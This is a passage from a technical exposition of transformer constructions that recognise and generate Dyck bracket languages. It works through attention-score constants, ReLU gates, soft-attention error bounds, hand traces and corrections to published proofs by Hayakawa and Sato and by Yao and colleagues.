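C1 puts the scores in the right order, but they must also be far apart for soft attention to pick out one bracket. With C1 = 20 and C2 = 1, the softmax gives `[` only about 40 per cent of the weight, so the output would be a blend of several type codes. Raising C1 would not fix this, because `{` and `[` both have a depth term of exactly 1 and their scores differ by 0.425 for any C1. C2 multiplies that difference, and with C2 = 10, `[` receives 98.6 per cent of the weight. C2 cannot replace C1, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their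 order unchanged. Both constants have to grow with the length of the strings the network must handle.

Yang and colleagues give a general method for the same problem. If the best score at each position exceeds every lower score by more than some γ, adding γ · j/n or −γ/j breaks ties in favour of the rightmost position without letting a lower score overtake the best one. C1 widens the gap between scores instead of shrinking the tie-breaker, which has the same effect because the ranking depends only on the ratio between the two.

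### What the fourth layer fetches

The value at each position is its bracket's type code, and the start token's type code is the zero vector. If attention puts all its weight on the highest score, the result at position i is as follows:

- At a closing bracket with an opening bracket at depth d_i + 1 before it, attention returns the type code of the nearest such bracket. After a valid prefix, this is the partner.
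- A closing bracket with no such opening bracket falls back on the start token and gets the zero vector.
- Opening brackets get the zero vector too, because of the start term.

Every entry of a real type code is +1 or −1, so the zero vector never matches a partner's code. One number per entry is therefore enough to detect both a partner of the wrong type and a missing partner. This requires at least one entry, but log2 k is 0 when k = 1, so a network that handles Dyck-1 has to keep one anyway. Soft attention returns only an approximation of these codes, and the later steps have to tolerate the difference.

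Without a start token, the first bracket has to be both the fallback and a possible partner. In their nine-layer network, Hayakawa and Sato separate the two roles by copying each bracket's embedding one position to the right. The query at position i still describes bracket i, but the key and value at position j describe bracket j − 1. This leaves position 1 free to represent the start. The shift loses nothing, because a recogniser never has to match a bracket with itself.

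### The depth-matching layer of 2021

Yao and colleagues use the same idea for the bounded language Dyck-(k,D). In the second layer of their generator, the score that position i gives to position j is

20D² · (depth match) + j/n + 2 · openness

Here the depth match is the dot product of the two depth codes, n is the input length, and openness is 1 for opening brackets and the start token and 0 for closing brackets. Because the gap between depth codes is 1/(10D²), being at the wrong depth lowers a bracket's score by more than 2, and being a closing bracket lowers it by 2. The position part adds at most 1, so it cannot offset either loss. An opening bracket at the right depth therefore scores above 20D² + 2, and every other bracket scores at most 20D² + 1. With a depth limit of D = 3, these bounds are 182 and 181.

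The factor 20D² serves the same purpose as C1 but depends only on the depth limit. The score has no counterpart to C2 because this head uses hard attention, even though the theorem is about a soft-attention network. A soft-attention version would need such a multiplier, and it would have to grow with n because the position part of the score differs by only 1/n between neighbouring positions.

In Yao and colleagues' generator for Dyck-k without a depth limit, the gap is only 1/(10n²). They keep the factor at 20 and reduce the position part to j/n³, rather than raising the factor to 20n² to match the smaller gap. A wrong depth then lowers the score by more than 2/n², while position adds at most 1/n². This is why their unbounded version needs the unusual positional encoding i/n³.

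The two designs also use the start token differently. Yao and colleagues treat it as an opening bracket with its own depth, so it matches only when no bracket is open. Their recogniser does not need a universal fallback because it detects negative depths separately, by clipping.

Both designs need large constants because they represent each depth with only two numbers. A review of the generator in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a version with orthogonal depth embeddings. When these have unit length, the dot product of two embeddings is 1 for equal depths and 0 otherwise, so a modest constant separates them. But D + 1 depths need embeddings with at least D + 1 entries, so no fixed width is enough if nesting depth is unlimited.

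### Generators use the depth itself

To determine which closing bracket may come next, a generator needs the top of the stack after position i. This is in slot d_i, which holds the latest opening bracket at depth d_i, including position i itself. When a recogniser checks a closing bracket at position i, that bracket has already emptied its partner's slot. The recogniser therefore needs the latest opening bracket at depth d_i + 1, which is the one a generator would look up at position i − 1. For example, the `)` at position 5 of `{}[()]` has depth 1. The latest opening bracket at depth 1 is `[`, which may close next, but the partner of `)` is `(`, at depth 2.

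Yao and colleagues use this relation directly by having their recogniser match on the previous depth, d_(i−1), which is d_i + 1 at a closing bracket and d_i − 1 at an opening one. The feed-forward part of their first layer prepares the codes for both values, then subtracts 1 from every entry of the unwanted code. Those entries lie between 0 and 1, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

Their recogniser still needs one more layer than their generator. The generator can predict from the vector at the current position as soon as it has the top of the stack. The recogniser compares types in the feed-forward part of its second layer, after that layer's attention has finished. The results then sit at many different positions, and only another attention layer can bring them to the last one. (The corollary that states this three-layer result says "generate" where its proof shows recognition.)

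| Step | Yao and colleagues, generator | Yao and colleagues, recogniser | Hayakawa and Sato, generator | Hayakawa and Sato, recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position code | given with the input | given with the input | layer 1 | layer 1 |
| Depth | layer 1 | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 2 |
| Shifted depth | not needed | layer 1 | not needed | layer 3 |
| Finding the bracket | layer 2 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
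| Collecting errors | not needed | layer 3 | not needed | layer 5 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The totals are not quite comparable because Yao and colleagues allow several ReLU steps inside one feed-forward part, while Hayakawa and Sato allow only one and so need a separate layer for the shifted depth.

The three-layer generator of Hayakawa and Sato computes the position code and the depth exactly as their recogniser does. Its third layer uses the recogniser's matching score with d_i in place of d_i + 1. The start term must also be removed, although they describe the substitution as the only change to the attention. With the start term, every opening bracket would fetch the zero vector, and after `([` the network could not determine that `]` is allowed and `)` is not. Without it, an opening bracket is its own nearest match, which is correct because it is the next bracket to close. At depth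 0 no opening bracket matches, so the network attends to the start token.

The network then has to reproduce a particular random process. At depth 0, the process opens a bracket with probability r and otherwise ends the string. At greater depths, it opens a bracket with probability q and otherwise closes the most recent unclosed one. It chooses the type of each opening bracket with fixed probabilities. The third layer's feed-forward block switches between these two cases using sin θ(d), which is 0 at depth 0 and at least sin θ(1) at any greater depth.

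The output layer compares the fetched code with the code of each closing bracket. With m entries per code, the dot product is m for the correct type and at most m − 2 for any other. A constant C0 magnifies this difference. The total variation distance between the network's predictions and the true ones (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most 2(k + 1) · e^(−C0). For eight bracket types, C0 = 7.5 keeps this distance below 0.01.

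That bound assumes hard attention. With soft attention, C0 also magnifies errors in the fetched code, so a more accurate prediction requires sharper attention as well as a larger C0. The generator of Yao and colleagues has a simpler target. Its output layer gives all permitted symbols the same score and every other symbol a score at least 1 lower. The generator also rules out opening brackets when the depth has reached D or when the remaining positions are only just enough to close every open bracket.

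## From real numbers to a yes or no

After the fourth layer's attention, each closing bracket's position holds its own type code and the one it fetched. The network has to turn these pairs into a single number with the right sign. A ReLU block computes a continuous function, so it can separate two groups of inputs cleanly only if there is an empty interval between them. The construction therefore places each threshold in such an interval, and most of the proof consists of showing that these intervals exist.

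### Logic gates from ReLU units

Yao and colleagues build their feed-forward blocks from six small gates. In the table, R(x) is max(x, 0), and c is a positive constant.

| Gate | Formula | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AND | R(x1 + … + xm − m + 1) | 1 if every bit is 1, otherwise 0 |
| NOT | R(1 − x) | 1 if x = 0, and 0 if x = 1 |
| OR | R(1 − R(1 − x1 − … − xm)) | 1 if any bit is 1, otherwise 0 |
| SAME | AND, over all entries j, of (xj OR NOT yj) AND (NOT xj OR yj) | 1 if two codes agree in every entry, otherwise 0 |
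| GREATERTHAN | R(1 − R(c − R(x − y))/c) | 1 if x is at least y + c, and 0 if x is at most y |
| EQUAL | NOT GREATERTHAN(x, y) AND NOT GREATERTHAN(y, x) | 1 if x = y, and 0 if x and y differ by at least c |

The lemma as printed has two small errors. It joins the entries in SAME with OR, so the codes (0, 1) and (0, 0) would count as the same because their first entries agree. Its definition of EQUAL also uses a gate called GREATEREQUAL where it should use GREATERTHAN.

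AND, OR, NOT and SAME take bits, and two different bits are always 1 apart. GREATERTHAN and EQUAL take arbitrary real numbers, so they need a constant c, the smallest difference they have to resolve. The output of GREATERTHAN rises linearly from 0 at x = y to 1 at x = y + c, with slope 1/c. With c = 0.1, if x exceeds y by 0.03, the output is 0.3, which is neither true nor false. The designer must prove that unequal inputs always differ by at least c, and must know c in advance because 1/c is one of the weights.

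This causes no trouble for the bounded language Dyck-(k,D). The generator uses EQUAL to test whether the depth is 0 or D, and the sines of two different depth angles differ by an amount of order 1/D², which is fixed once D is fixed. Without a depth limit, the difference can be as small as order 1/n², so no constant c works at every length.

Yao and colleagues repair this with layer normalisation. To test whether a = b, their network computes the pair

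(R(a − b), R(1/n² − R(a − b)))

and normalises it. If a = b, the pair is (0, 1/n²), which becomes (0, 1). If a exceeds b by at least 1/n², the second entry is 0, and the pair becomes (1, 0). The first entry is now 0 or 1, so an ordinary EQUAL gate with a constant c can test it. A second pair, with a and b exchanged, covers the case in which b is larger. The number 1/n² still has to enter the network from somewhere, so the repair does not make the construction uniform.

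Yang and colleagues compute the same comparison more simply. The GREATERTHAN formula in the table nests three ReLU steps, but (R(x − y) − R(x − y − c))/c is the same function in one step with two units. If the gap c varies by position, they leave out the division by c and supply the gap as a second input, so the gate returns 0 or c instead of 0 or 1. This suits the quotients that attention produces, whose gaps shrink in proportion to 1/i.

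Yang and colleagues recommend encoding true and false with a minimum distance between the two values, such as 0 and 1 or −1 and +1. Without that gap, negation can be impossible for a continuous function. For example, if every number up to 0 means false and every positive number means true, negation would have to send 0 to a positive number and every number just above 0 to 0 or below. Hayakawa and Sato use a looser encoding that also keeps a gap, with any number above 1 meaning true and any number below −1 meaning false.

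Hayakawa and Sato also have limited computation available, since each of their feed-forward blocks contains a single ReLU step. Yang and colleagues show that one step can compute any Boolean function of a given number of bits, with one unit for each combination of inputs that should return 1. Comparing two type codes this way takes k units, one for each type, because the codes agree in exactly k of the possible combinations. For 1,024 types, that is 1,024 units. Adding up the absolute differences between entries takes two units per entry, or 20 units for 1,024 types, but the result is a sum rather than a 0 or 1.

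### Recovering exact codes from soft attention

The fetched code must be accurate enough for the comparison that follows. Hayakawa and Sato describe the fourth layer as if all the attention went to the highest-scoring token, but add that it is enough for that token to receive more than two thirds of the weight.

To see why, take one entry of the code. Its value at every token is −1, 0 or 1, where 0 occurs only at the start token. Let v be the value at the right token and p the weight on that token. The other tokens share the remaining weight, 1 − p, and their values lie between −1 and 1. The fetched number y therefore lies within 1 − p of p·v:

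- If v = 1, then y is at least 2p − 1.
- If v = 0, then y lies between −(1 − p) and 1 − p.
- If v = −1, then y is at most 1 − 2p.

When p is above 2/3, 1 − p is below 1/3 and 2p − 1 is above 1/3. The three ranges do not overlap, so y determines v.

The bound cannot be lower, because when p is exactly 2/3, two different right values can give the same y. If the right value is 1 and the rest of the weight falls on tokens with value −1, y is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If the right value is 0 and the rest falls on tokens with value 1, y is again 1/3. No later layer could distinguish the two cases. If the only values were −1 and +1, the sign of y would be enough, and any weight above one half would do. The requirement rises to two thirds because the value can also be the zero vector, which marks a missing partner.

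Two thirds is enough to determine v in principle, but a ReLU block also needs a gap for its ramps. Just above p = 2/3, the ranges almost touch at 1/3 and −1/3. With p at least 0.7, a right value of 0 gives y between −0.3 and 0.3, and a right value of 1 gives y of at least 0.4. The interval from 0.3 to 0.4 is then empty, as is its mirror image below zero. Hayakawa and Sato round the entries with a staircase that has one step on each side of zero. The formula they print has sign slips, but a correct one is easy to derive. Let each ramp begin in the middle of its gap, at a distance of 0.35 from zero, and let w be its width:

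S(y) = [R(y − 0.35) − R(y − 0.35 − w) − R(−y − 0.35) + R(−y − 0.35 − w)] / w

For y between −0.35 and 0.35, all four terms are zero. Once y passes 0.35 + w, the first two terms differ by w, so S(y) = 1. Likewise, the last two terms make S(y) = −1 once y falls below −0.35 − w. The ramp from 0 to 1 must end before 0.4, where the values representing 1 begin, so w must be less than 0.05. With w = 0.04, S maps 0.28 to 0, 0.41 to 1 and −0.62 to −1.

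Yang and colleagues' general recipe for piecewise-linear functions gives a network of the same size. It writes such a function as the line through its first segment plus one ReLU unit at each point where the slope changes, weighted by the change in slope. The staircase is flat at both ends and changes slope at four points, so it needs four units per entry, and the width stays of order log k.

In Hayakawa and Sato's architecture, layer normalisation comes between the first matrix and the ReLU, so it multiplies the whole staircase by a positive factor that varies with position. A large constant in one entry of the normalised vector keeps this factor nearly the same everywhere. The staircase also uses the block's only ReLU step, so rounding first and comparing afterwards would take one more block than the five-layer network has. Sharper attention avoids both problems, because the comparison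 can tolerate a small error.

### The local check

Let t be the type code of the bracket at some position, t′ the code it fetched, o its openness and m the number of entries in a code. Write |t − t′| for the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The feed-forward block of the fourth layer computes

check = −2·|t − t′| + 2·C3·(o + 1) + 2, where C3 = 2(m + 1)

The bracket is acceptable if the result is positive and an error if it is negative. The block computes each absolute difference with two ReLU units, since |x| = R(x) + R(−x). The other two terms are never negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The formula takes 2m + 2 units and one step.

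At a closing bracket, o + 1 is 0, so the middle term vanishes and the formula reduces to 2 − 2·|t − t′|. Identical codes give 2. Codes of different types differ by 2 in at least one entry, so they give −2 or less. The constant at the end of the formula therefore puts zero halfway between the values for a match and the smallest possible mismatch.

An opening bracket always passes the check because o + 1 is 2 there, which makes the middle term large enough to outweigh any difference between the codes. Even if the bracket fetched a code that differed in every entry, the check would be 4m + 10.

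The block's layer normalisation multiplies the check by a factor that depends on the same quantities:

4·√(m / (2·(sum of squared differences between t and t′) + (o + 1)² + 1))

The squared differences add up to at most 4m and (o + 1)² is at most 4, so the denominator is at most 8m + 5, which is never more than 16m. The factor is therefore at least 1, so normalisation keeps the sign of the check and never moves it closer to zero. The next table gives the check before and after this step, with numbers for four bracket types, where m = 2.

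| Token | Fetched code | Check | Check, m = 2 | After normalisation, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | zero vector | 4m + 6 | 14 | 56 |
| Opening bracket | zero vector | 6m + 10 | 22 | 41.5 |
| Closing bracket | same type | 2 | 2 | 11.3 |
| Closing bracket | type that differs in one entry | −2 | −2 | −3.8 |
| Closing bracket | type that differs in every entry | 2 − 4m | −6 | −8.2 |
| Closing bracket | zero vector (no partner) | 2 − 2m | −2 | −5.1 |

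The last row requires m to be at least 2. When m = 1, a missing partner gives a check of exactly 0, so networks for one or two bracket types need a small fix.

The comparison also tolerates small errors without a staircase. If the right token receives weight p, each fetched entry is off by at most 2(1 − p). A correct closing bracket then has a check of at least 2 − 4m(1 − p), which is above 1 when 1 − p < 1/(4m). Under the same condition, the check is below −1 for a bracket of the wrong type, and also for a bracket without a partner if m ≥ 2.

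For eight types, m is 3 and the right token must receive more than 91.7 per cent of the attention weight. For a thousand types, m is 10 and the threshold rises to 97.5 per cent. The staircase would lower it to 70 per cent for any number of types, but the multiplier C2 on the attention scores can make attention sharp enough without another layer.

### Only the first error has to be right

The rule for finding partners holds only after a valid prefix, so a single error can make every later check unreliable. The check at the first error is still reliable, and it is negative. In a valid prefix, every check is reliable and positive. A string is therefore a valid prefix exactly when none of its checks is negative.

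Checks after the first error can be positive or negative. In `(][]`, the error is the first `]`. The second `]` matches the preceding `[` and gets a positive check, even though no continuation could make the string valid. In `([)]`, the error is the `)`, and the final `]` retrieves the code of `(` and gets a negative check. These later checks don't change the result, because the first negative check already rejects the string and no later check can reverse that.

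By this argument, the Transformer does not need to stop at the first error, as a stack machine does automatically. It processes all positions at once and cannot halt the later ones. Its checks need only be conditionally correct, provided that the last step tests for any negative value rather than, for instance, taking a vote.

### Gathering the checks

The fifth layer performs this test with attention. Let q_j be the normalised check at position j, and q_0 its value at the start token. The score that every position gives to token j is

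- 0 if j is the start token,
- −C5 · q_j if j is a bracket,

where C5 is a large positive constant. The raw formula would give the start token −C5 · q_0, which is very low, because q_0 is the largest positive check in the table. The key therefore adds q_0 back at the start token. A designer can do this with a fixed weight because the start token sees only itself, so q_0 depends on nothing but the number of types.

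Every normalised check is above 1 or below −1. If no check is negative, all brackets score below −C5 and the start token, at 0, receives nearly all the weight. If any check is negative, its bracket scores above C5 and takes the weight away from the start token. The value is 0 at the start token and 1 at every bracket, so attention returns the total weight on brackets, called the error signal, e. With idealised hard attention, e is 0 for a valid prefix and 1 for any other string.

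Soft attention comes close to these values. For a string of n brackets, e is below n·exp(−C5) if there is no error and above 1 − exp(−C5) if there is one. With 1,000 brackets and C5 = 12, e is below 0.0062 for a valid prefix and above 0.99999 for any other string. The first bound contains n because the tiny weights on the correct brackets add up, so C5 has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

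In the Dyck-k network, a single negative check outweighs any number of correct brackets. Averaging error flags would be simpler, but one error among n brackets would then contribute only about 1/n. Hayakawa and Sato's recogniser for Shuffle-Dyck-k, the language in which each bracket type only has to balance separately, has this weakness. Each position stores a positive number if the count for its own bracket type has gone negative, and 0 otherwise, and the last attention layer averages these numbers. For `)(` followed by many copies of `()`, only the first bracket's number is positive, so the average is sin θ(1)/(n + 1), where θ is the depth angle. The final classifier has to subtract a threshold smaller than this average, so no single threshold works for all lengths.

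### The final number and its bias

A valid prefix is a member of Dyck-k only if its depth at the end is zero. The depth code from the second layer is still present in the vector at the last position, so the feed-forward block of the fifth layer can combine it with the error signal. It collects the three numbers e, cos θ(d) and sin θ(d), normalises them, applies the ReLU and adds the first and the last. Since the squares of the cosine and the sine add up to 1, the length of the vector is √(1 + e²), and the result is

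r = (e + max(sin θ(d), 0)) / √(1 + e²)

The sum does not include the cosine, but the block needs it for normalisation. For a string in the language, e and sin θ(d) are both 0, so normalising a vector with only those two entries would divide zero by zero. The cosine is 1 for such a string, so including it gives the vector length 1.

The ReLU discards the sine when the final depth is negative. This does not affect the answer, because a string that ends below zero must contain a closing bracket that arrived when the depth was zero, or an earlier error, so e is already 1.

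With hard attention, r takes these values:

- For a member, r is exactly 0.
- For a valid prefix that leaves brackets open, r is sin θ(d), which is at least sin θ(1).
- For a string with an error, r is at least 1/√2.

All strings outside the language therefore have r of at least sin θ(1)/√2. Hayakawa and Sato's proof uses this bound, which is looser than hard attention requires. For strings with brackets left open, however, the bound holds for any e between 0 and 1, so a small leftover error signal from soft attention cannot invalidate it.

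The last linear map computes b − r, where the bias b is half of that bound:

b = sin θ(1) / (2√2)

A member of the language gets exactly b and every other string gets −b or less, so the margin is b on both sides. A designer can calculate this margin because sin θ(1) is 1/√(1 + e^(2a)), where a is the attention score of the start token in the counting layers. For e^a = 10, the values are as follows.

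| String | Error signal | Final depth | r | Output b − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `([])` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |
| `([]` | 0 | 1 | 0.099 | −0.064 |
| `([)]` | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.672 |
| `([)` | 1 | 1 | 0.777 | −0.742 |

The hardest strings to reject are those with a single bracket left open, so they determine the margin. Decreasing a widens the margin, to 0.25 for e^a = 1, but also pushes the angles of large depths closer together, which makes the partner search harder. The margin does not depend on the string length n, whereas an output of ±1/n, which Hahn's lemma would still allow, approaches zero as n grows.

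Without the bias, the output would be −r, which is 0 for members and negative for all other strings. Under the convention that Yang and colleagues describe as very common, the network accepts a string only if its output is positive, so it would reject every string.

Counting an output of 0 as acceptance would work only for the idealised network. With soft attention, the correct brackets keep a little weight, so a member's error signal r is slightly above 0, −r is slightly below 0, and the network would reject the string. The bias moves the threshold into the middle of the gap between members and non-members. With e^a = 10, C5 = 12 and 1,000 brackets, the leftover weight lowers a member's output from 0.035 to no less than 0.029, which is still clearly positive.

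## Running the network by hand

Setting a = 0 and k = 2 makes the five-layer network small enough to run with a pocket calculator. With a = 0, the start token has the same attention score as every bracket in the counting layers, so e^a = 1. With k = 2, there is a single type entry, −1 for round brackets and +1 for square ones. The numbers below were calculated from the formulas in Hayakawa and Sato's 2024 proof, not quoted from it. The fourth and fifth layers use idealised hard attention at first, and softmax afterwards.

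### A string that belongs to the language

This is the whole computation for `([])`. Each code is a pair (cosine, sine).

| | Start token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 1: position code | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.447, 0.894) | (0.316, 0.949) | (0.243, 0.970) |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2: average openness | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
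| Layer 2: companion value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Layer 2: depth code | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.447, 0.894) | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 3: code for depth + 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.447, 0.894) | (0.316, 0.949) | (0.447, 0.894) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Layer 4: token fetched | start | start | start | `[` | `(` |
| Own type, fetched type | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | +1, 0 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Local check | 10 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
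| Local check, normalised | 28.3 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Layer 5: error signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.250 | −0.457 | −0.644 | −0.457 | 0.250 |

The brackets at positions 1 and 3 both have depth 1, but their average openness is 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. Their companion values are also 1/2 and 1/4, so both brackets get the same depth code.

In the two rows of depth codes, each closing bracket's code for depth + 1 matches the depth code of its partner. At `]` the code for depth + 1 is (0.447, 0.894), which matches `[`. At `)` it is (0.707, 0.707), which matches `(`. It also matches `]`, but closing brackets lose 2 points in the attention score, so `(` scores higher.

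For the last bracket, the fourth layer's scores with C1 = 20 are as follows, before the multiplication by C2.

| Token | Depth term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1 | −0.970 | 19.030 |
| `(` | 1 | −0.514 | 19.486 |
| `[` | 0.949 | −0.217 | 18.757 |
| `]` | −1 | −0.077 | −20.077 |
| `)` | −1.293 | 0 | −25.858 |

The true partner `(` has the highest score. With C1 = 1, the nearer `[` would score higher, 0.732 against 0.486 for `(`. Any C1 above about 5.8 prevents this for `([])`.

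The last row of the large table gives the output for every prefix, with a bias of 0.25. The network accepts the empty string and `([])`, and rejects `(`, `([` and `([]`, which are valid prefixes with brackets still open.

Softmax attention gives nearly the same result with modest constants. With C1 = 20, C2 = 10 and C5 = 3, where C5 is the multiplier in the fifth layer, `]` puts 99.97 per cent of its weight on `[`, and `)` puts 98.9 per cent on `(`. The two normalised checks fall from 8 to 7.997 and 7.905, and the output is still 0.250 to three decimal places.

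### Strings that fail in different ways

| String | Normalised checks | Error signal | Final depth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `([)]` | 24.2, 24.2, −2.67, −2.67 | 1 | 0 | −0.457 |
| `((` | 24.2, 24.2 | 0 | 2 | −0.644 |
| `)` | 0 | 1/2 | −1 | −0.197 |

`([)]` has the same depths as `([])`, so it also has the same depth codes and fourth-layer attention weights. The only problem is that the closing brackets fetch the wrong values. The `)` has type −1 but fetches +1 from `[`, and the `]` has type +1 but fetches −1 from `(`. Each check is 2 − 2·2 = −2, or −2.67 after normalisation. The final depth is 0, so only the error signal causes the rejection.

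Neither bracket in `((` has an error, so the error signal is 0. The output is 0.25 − sin θ(2) = 0.25 − 0.894 = −0.644. For a single open bracket, the output is 0.25 − 0.707 = −0.457.

With the softmax constants above, all three outputs agree with the table to three decimals.

### The unmatched closing bracket

According to the 2024 proof, the output should be −0.25 or less for strings outside the language when a = 0, but the string `)` gives −0.197. The arithmetic is correct, and the discrepancy comes from one inequality in the proof.

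That inequality's upper bound on the check, −4 + 2 = −2, is correct for a closing bracket whose partner has the wrong type, but it fails for one with no partner when there is a single type entry. The zero vector that marks a missing partner is then only 1 away from either code, so the check is exactly 0.

In the fifth layer, the start token and the unmatched bracket then both score 0. Softmax splits the weight equally between them, and a larger C5 doesn't help because it multiplies zero. The error signal is 1/2 instead of 1, and the output is

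0.25 − 0.5/√(1 + 0.25) = 0.25 − 0.447 = −0.197

The verdict is still correct, as it is for every string over two bracket types. If a string contains an error but has no negative check, it has at least one check of zero. With z such checks the error signal is z/(z + 1), so it is weakest when there is only one. For `))` the signal is 2/3 and the output is −0.305. Other values of a don't change the verdict either, since the bias is always below 0.354 and the tie subtracts at least 0.447. The output misses the margin in the proof only if e^a is below about 1.22. With e^a = 10, `)` gets −0.412, far below the −0.035 that the proof requires in that case.

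Relying on a tie is risky with soft attention. If the unmatched bracket gave a little weight to an opening bracket of its own type, its check would become slightly positive, and C5 would magnify that in favour of acceptance. The risk is small here because the unmatched bracket looks for depth 0 and every opening bracket before it has depth 1 or more, so the start token scores much higher than any of them. With C1 = 20 and C2 = 10, each opening bracket gets less than 10^(−21) of the weight.

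So the 2024 theorem holds for k = 2, at least with idealised attention, even though a step in its proof does not.

### The later version and the repair

Hayakawa and Sato changed the weights of this layer in the version they published in July 2025, in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The check is now

−4·|t − t′| + 2·C3·(o + 1) + 2, where C3 = 4(m + 1) and m is the number of type entries

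With one type entry, an unmatched closing bracket now has a check of −2, or −4.62 after normalisation. The error signal is 1 in the hard-attention limit, and the output for `)` is −0.457. The same version corrects the condition on C1 but keeps the mistake in the list of cases for the start term.

There is another repair that leaves the 2024 formula alone. Use at least two type entries, even when one would be enough to name the types, so that round is (−1, −1) and square is (+1, +1). C3 = 2(m + 1) then rises from 4 to 6. The checks for closing brackets become:

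| Closing bracket | One type entry, 2024 | Two type entries, 2024 | One type entry, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner of the same type | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partner of the other type | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| No partner | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns agree because writing the type bit twice doubles the distance between codes, which has the same effect as doubling the bit's weight. The larger C3 preserves the proof's bound for opening brackets, although the old value would also work at this size.

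Both repairs make the check stricter. In the 2024 version with one type entry, a closing bracket passes if the code it fetches is less than 1 away from its own code. The zero vector is exactly 1 away, which caused the tie. The repairs lower the threshold to 1/2, so the attention in the fourth layer has to be sharper. Any repair has to lower the threshold, because with one type entry it must lie between a perfect match at distance 0 and a missing partner at distance 1.

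### One bracket type

The printed formulas in both versions fail for k = 1. The normalisation in the fourth layer multiplies its output by a constant proportional to the square root of the number of type entries. There are no type entries when k = 1, so every check is 0, including the start token's. All tokens then tie in the fifth layer, and any string of n brackets gets an error signal of n/(n + 1).

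For `()` that is 2/3, and the output is −0.305. Longer strings do worse. The network accepts the empty string and rejects everything else.

Fixing only the constant is not enough. With no type entries, the distance between a bracket's code and the fetched code is always 0, so every closing bracket passes its check. The network would then accept both `)(`, with an output of 0.25, and `)`, because the last layer discards negative depths.

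The 2024 network works if the single bracket type has the code (−1, −1) and m = 2 in both the normalisation constant and C3. It then accepts `()` at 0.25 and rejects `)(` at −0.457. With the 2025 weights, a one-entry code is enough. Both repairs preserve the theorem's O(log k) width because each adds at most two entries to the type code.

### Strings to run on any construction

Running the network on a few short strings catches most of the mistakes that are easy to make, but testing can't prove a construction correct. In the table, D is the depth limit of a network for the bounded language Dyck-(k,D).

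| String | Right answer | What a wrong answer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | accept | No vector to read the output from, or a normalisation that divides zero by zero |
| `(` | reject | No test of the final depth, or too large a bias |
| `)` | reject | No proper code for a missing partner |
| `)(` | reject | An early error that does not reach the last position |
| `([)]` | reject | Separate counts for each type in place of matching |
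| `([(]))` | reject | A decision that rests on the last bracket's own check |
| `()[]` | accept | A partner search that ignores distance |
| `([])` | accept | A partner search that ignores depth |
| `(())` | accept | No start token, and no other way to tell two identical first symbols apart |
| `((([])))` | accept | Too small a C1 |
| `()()()()[]` | accept | Too small a C2 |
| `)(` and then 500 copies of `()` | reject | An error signal that fades with length |
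| D + 1 opening brackets, then their partners | accept for Dyck-k, reject for Dyck-(k,D) | A hidden depth limit, or a missing one |

Hayakawa and Sato use `([(]))` as an example of a string in Shuffle-Dyck-2 but not in Dyck-2. It is a stricter test than `([)]`. A network that used only the last check would reject `([)]` by luck, because the last bracket has the wrong partner. It would accept `([(]))`, where the errors are at positions 4 and 5 and the last bracket correctly matches the round bracket at position 1.

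The final row applies to two networks by Yao and colleagues, the three-layer recogniser and one that uses D + 1 layers for depth limit D.

The constants used so far fail the conditions in the rows for C1 and C2. The first `)` in `((([])))` should match the opening bracket at depth 3. With C1 = 20, that bracket scores 19.844, but the `[` at depth 4 is one step closer and scores 19.861. No value of C2 can reverse that order. With C2 = 10 and C5 = 3, the network rejects this valid string with an output of −0.332. Raising C1 to 340 satisfies the proof's condition for these depths, and the output returns to 0.250.

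In `()()()()[]` every opening bracket has depth 1, so C1 has no effect and the candidates differ only in distance. The final `]` should attend to `[`, but with C2 = 10 that bracket gets 44 per cent of the weight and the four `(` brackets share almost all the rest. The blended code is −0.12 instead of +1, and the network rejects the string at −0.387. With C2 = 100 it accepts the string at 0.250.

For the string with one `()` fewer, the fetched code is 0.85 away from the right one. The 2024 weights still accept the string at 0.154, but the 2025 weights reject it at −0.457, which is a drawback of the repair for k = 2. Sharper attention fixes this too, but a designer cannot swap one set of weights for the other and keep the same C2.

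Hence a network can reproduce every value in the first trace and still fail on a string of eight brackets.

Random strings are a poor substitute for this list because almost all of them are invalid. With two bracket types, only 1,619 of the 1,398,101 strings of at most ten brackets belong to Dyck-2, so a network that rejects everything classifies 99.88 per cent of the strings correctly. The broken network for k = 1 would likewise pass any test made up only of invalid strings. At this size, though, a computer can run the network on every string and compare each answer with that of a stack-based checker.

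## The other procedure: cancelling matched pairs layer by layer

A network can also recognise nested brackets without computing their depth. Every non-empty string in Dyck-k contains at least one opening bracket directly followed by its partner. Deleting all such pairs leaves a shorter string that is still in Dyck-k, so repeating the step eventually empties the string. For example, `([]{()})` shrinks to `({})`, then to `()` and finally to the empty string. If the string is not in the language, the process stops while some brackets remain. In `([)]`, no adjacent brackets match, so there is nothing to delete.

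Yao and colleagues built this procedure into a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognises Dyck-(k,D). Each of the first D layers performs one round of deletion, and the last layer checks whether any bracket is left.

### One round of cancelling

A Transformer cannot delete tokens, so the network marks them instead. Besides its type code t and its position i/n, each token has an openness bit o (1 for opening brackets, 0 for closing ones), a match bit m and an error bit e. Both m and e start at 0. The input's start token counts as an opening bracket, and its end token counts as a closing one.

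Each layer has one head that copies the token's own vector and two heads that fetch the nearest unmatched token on either side. The left head can attend only to earlier positions, and the right head only to later ones. Every query is 1, so position i gives position j these scores:

- left head, j < i: j/n − m_j
- right head, j > i: 1 − j/n − m_j

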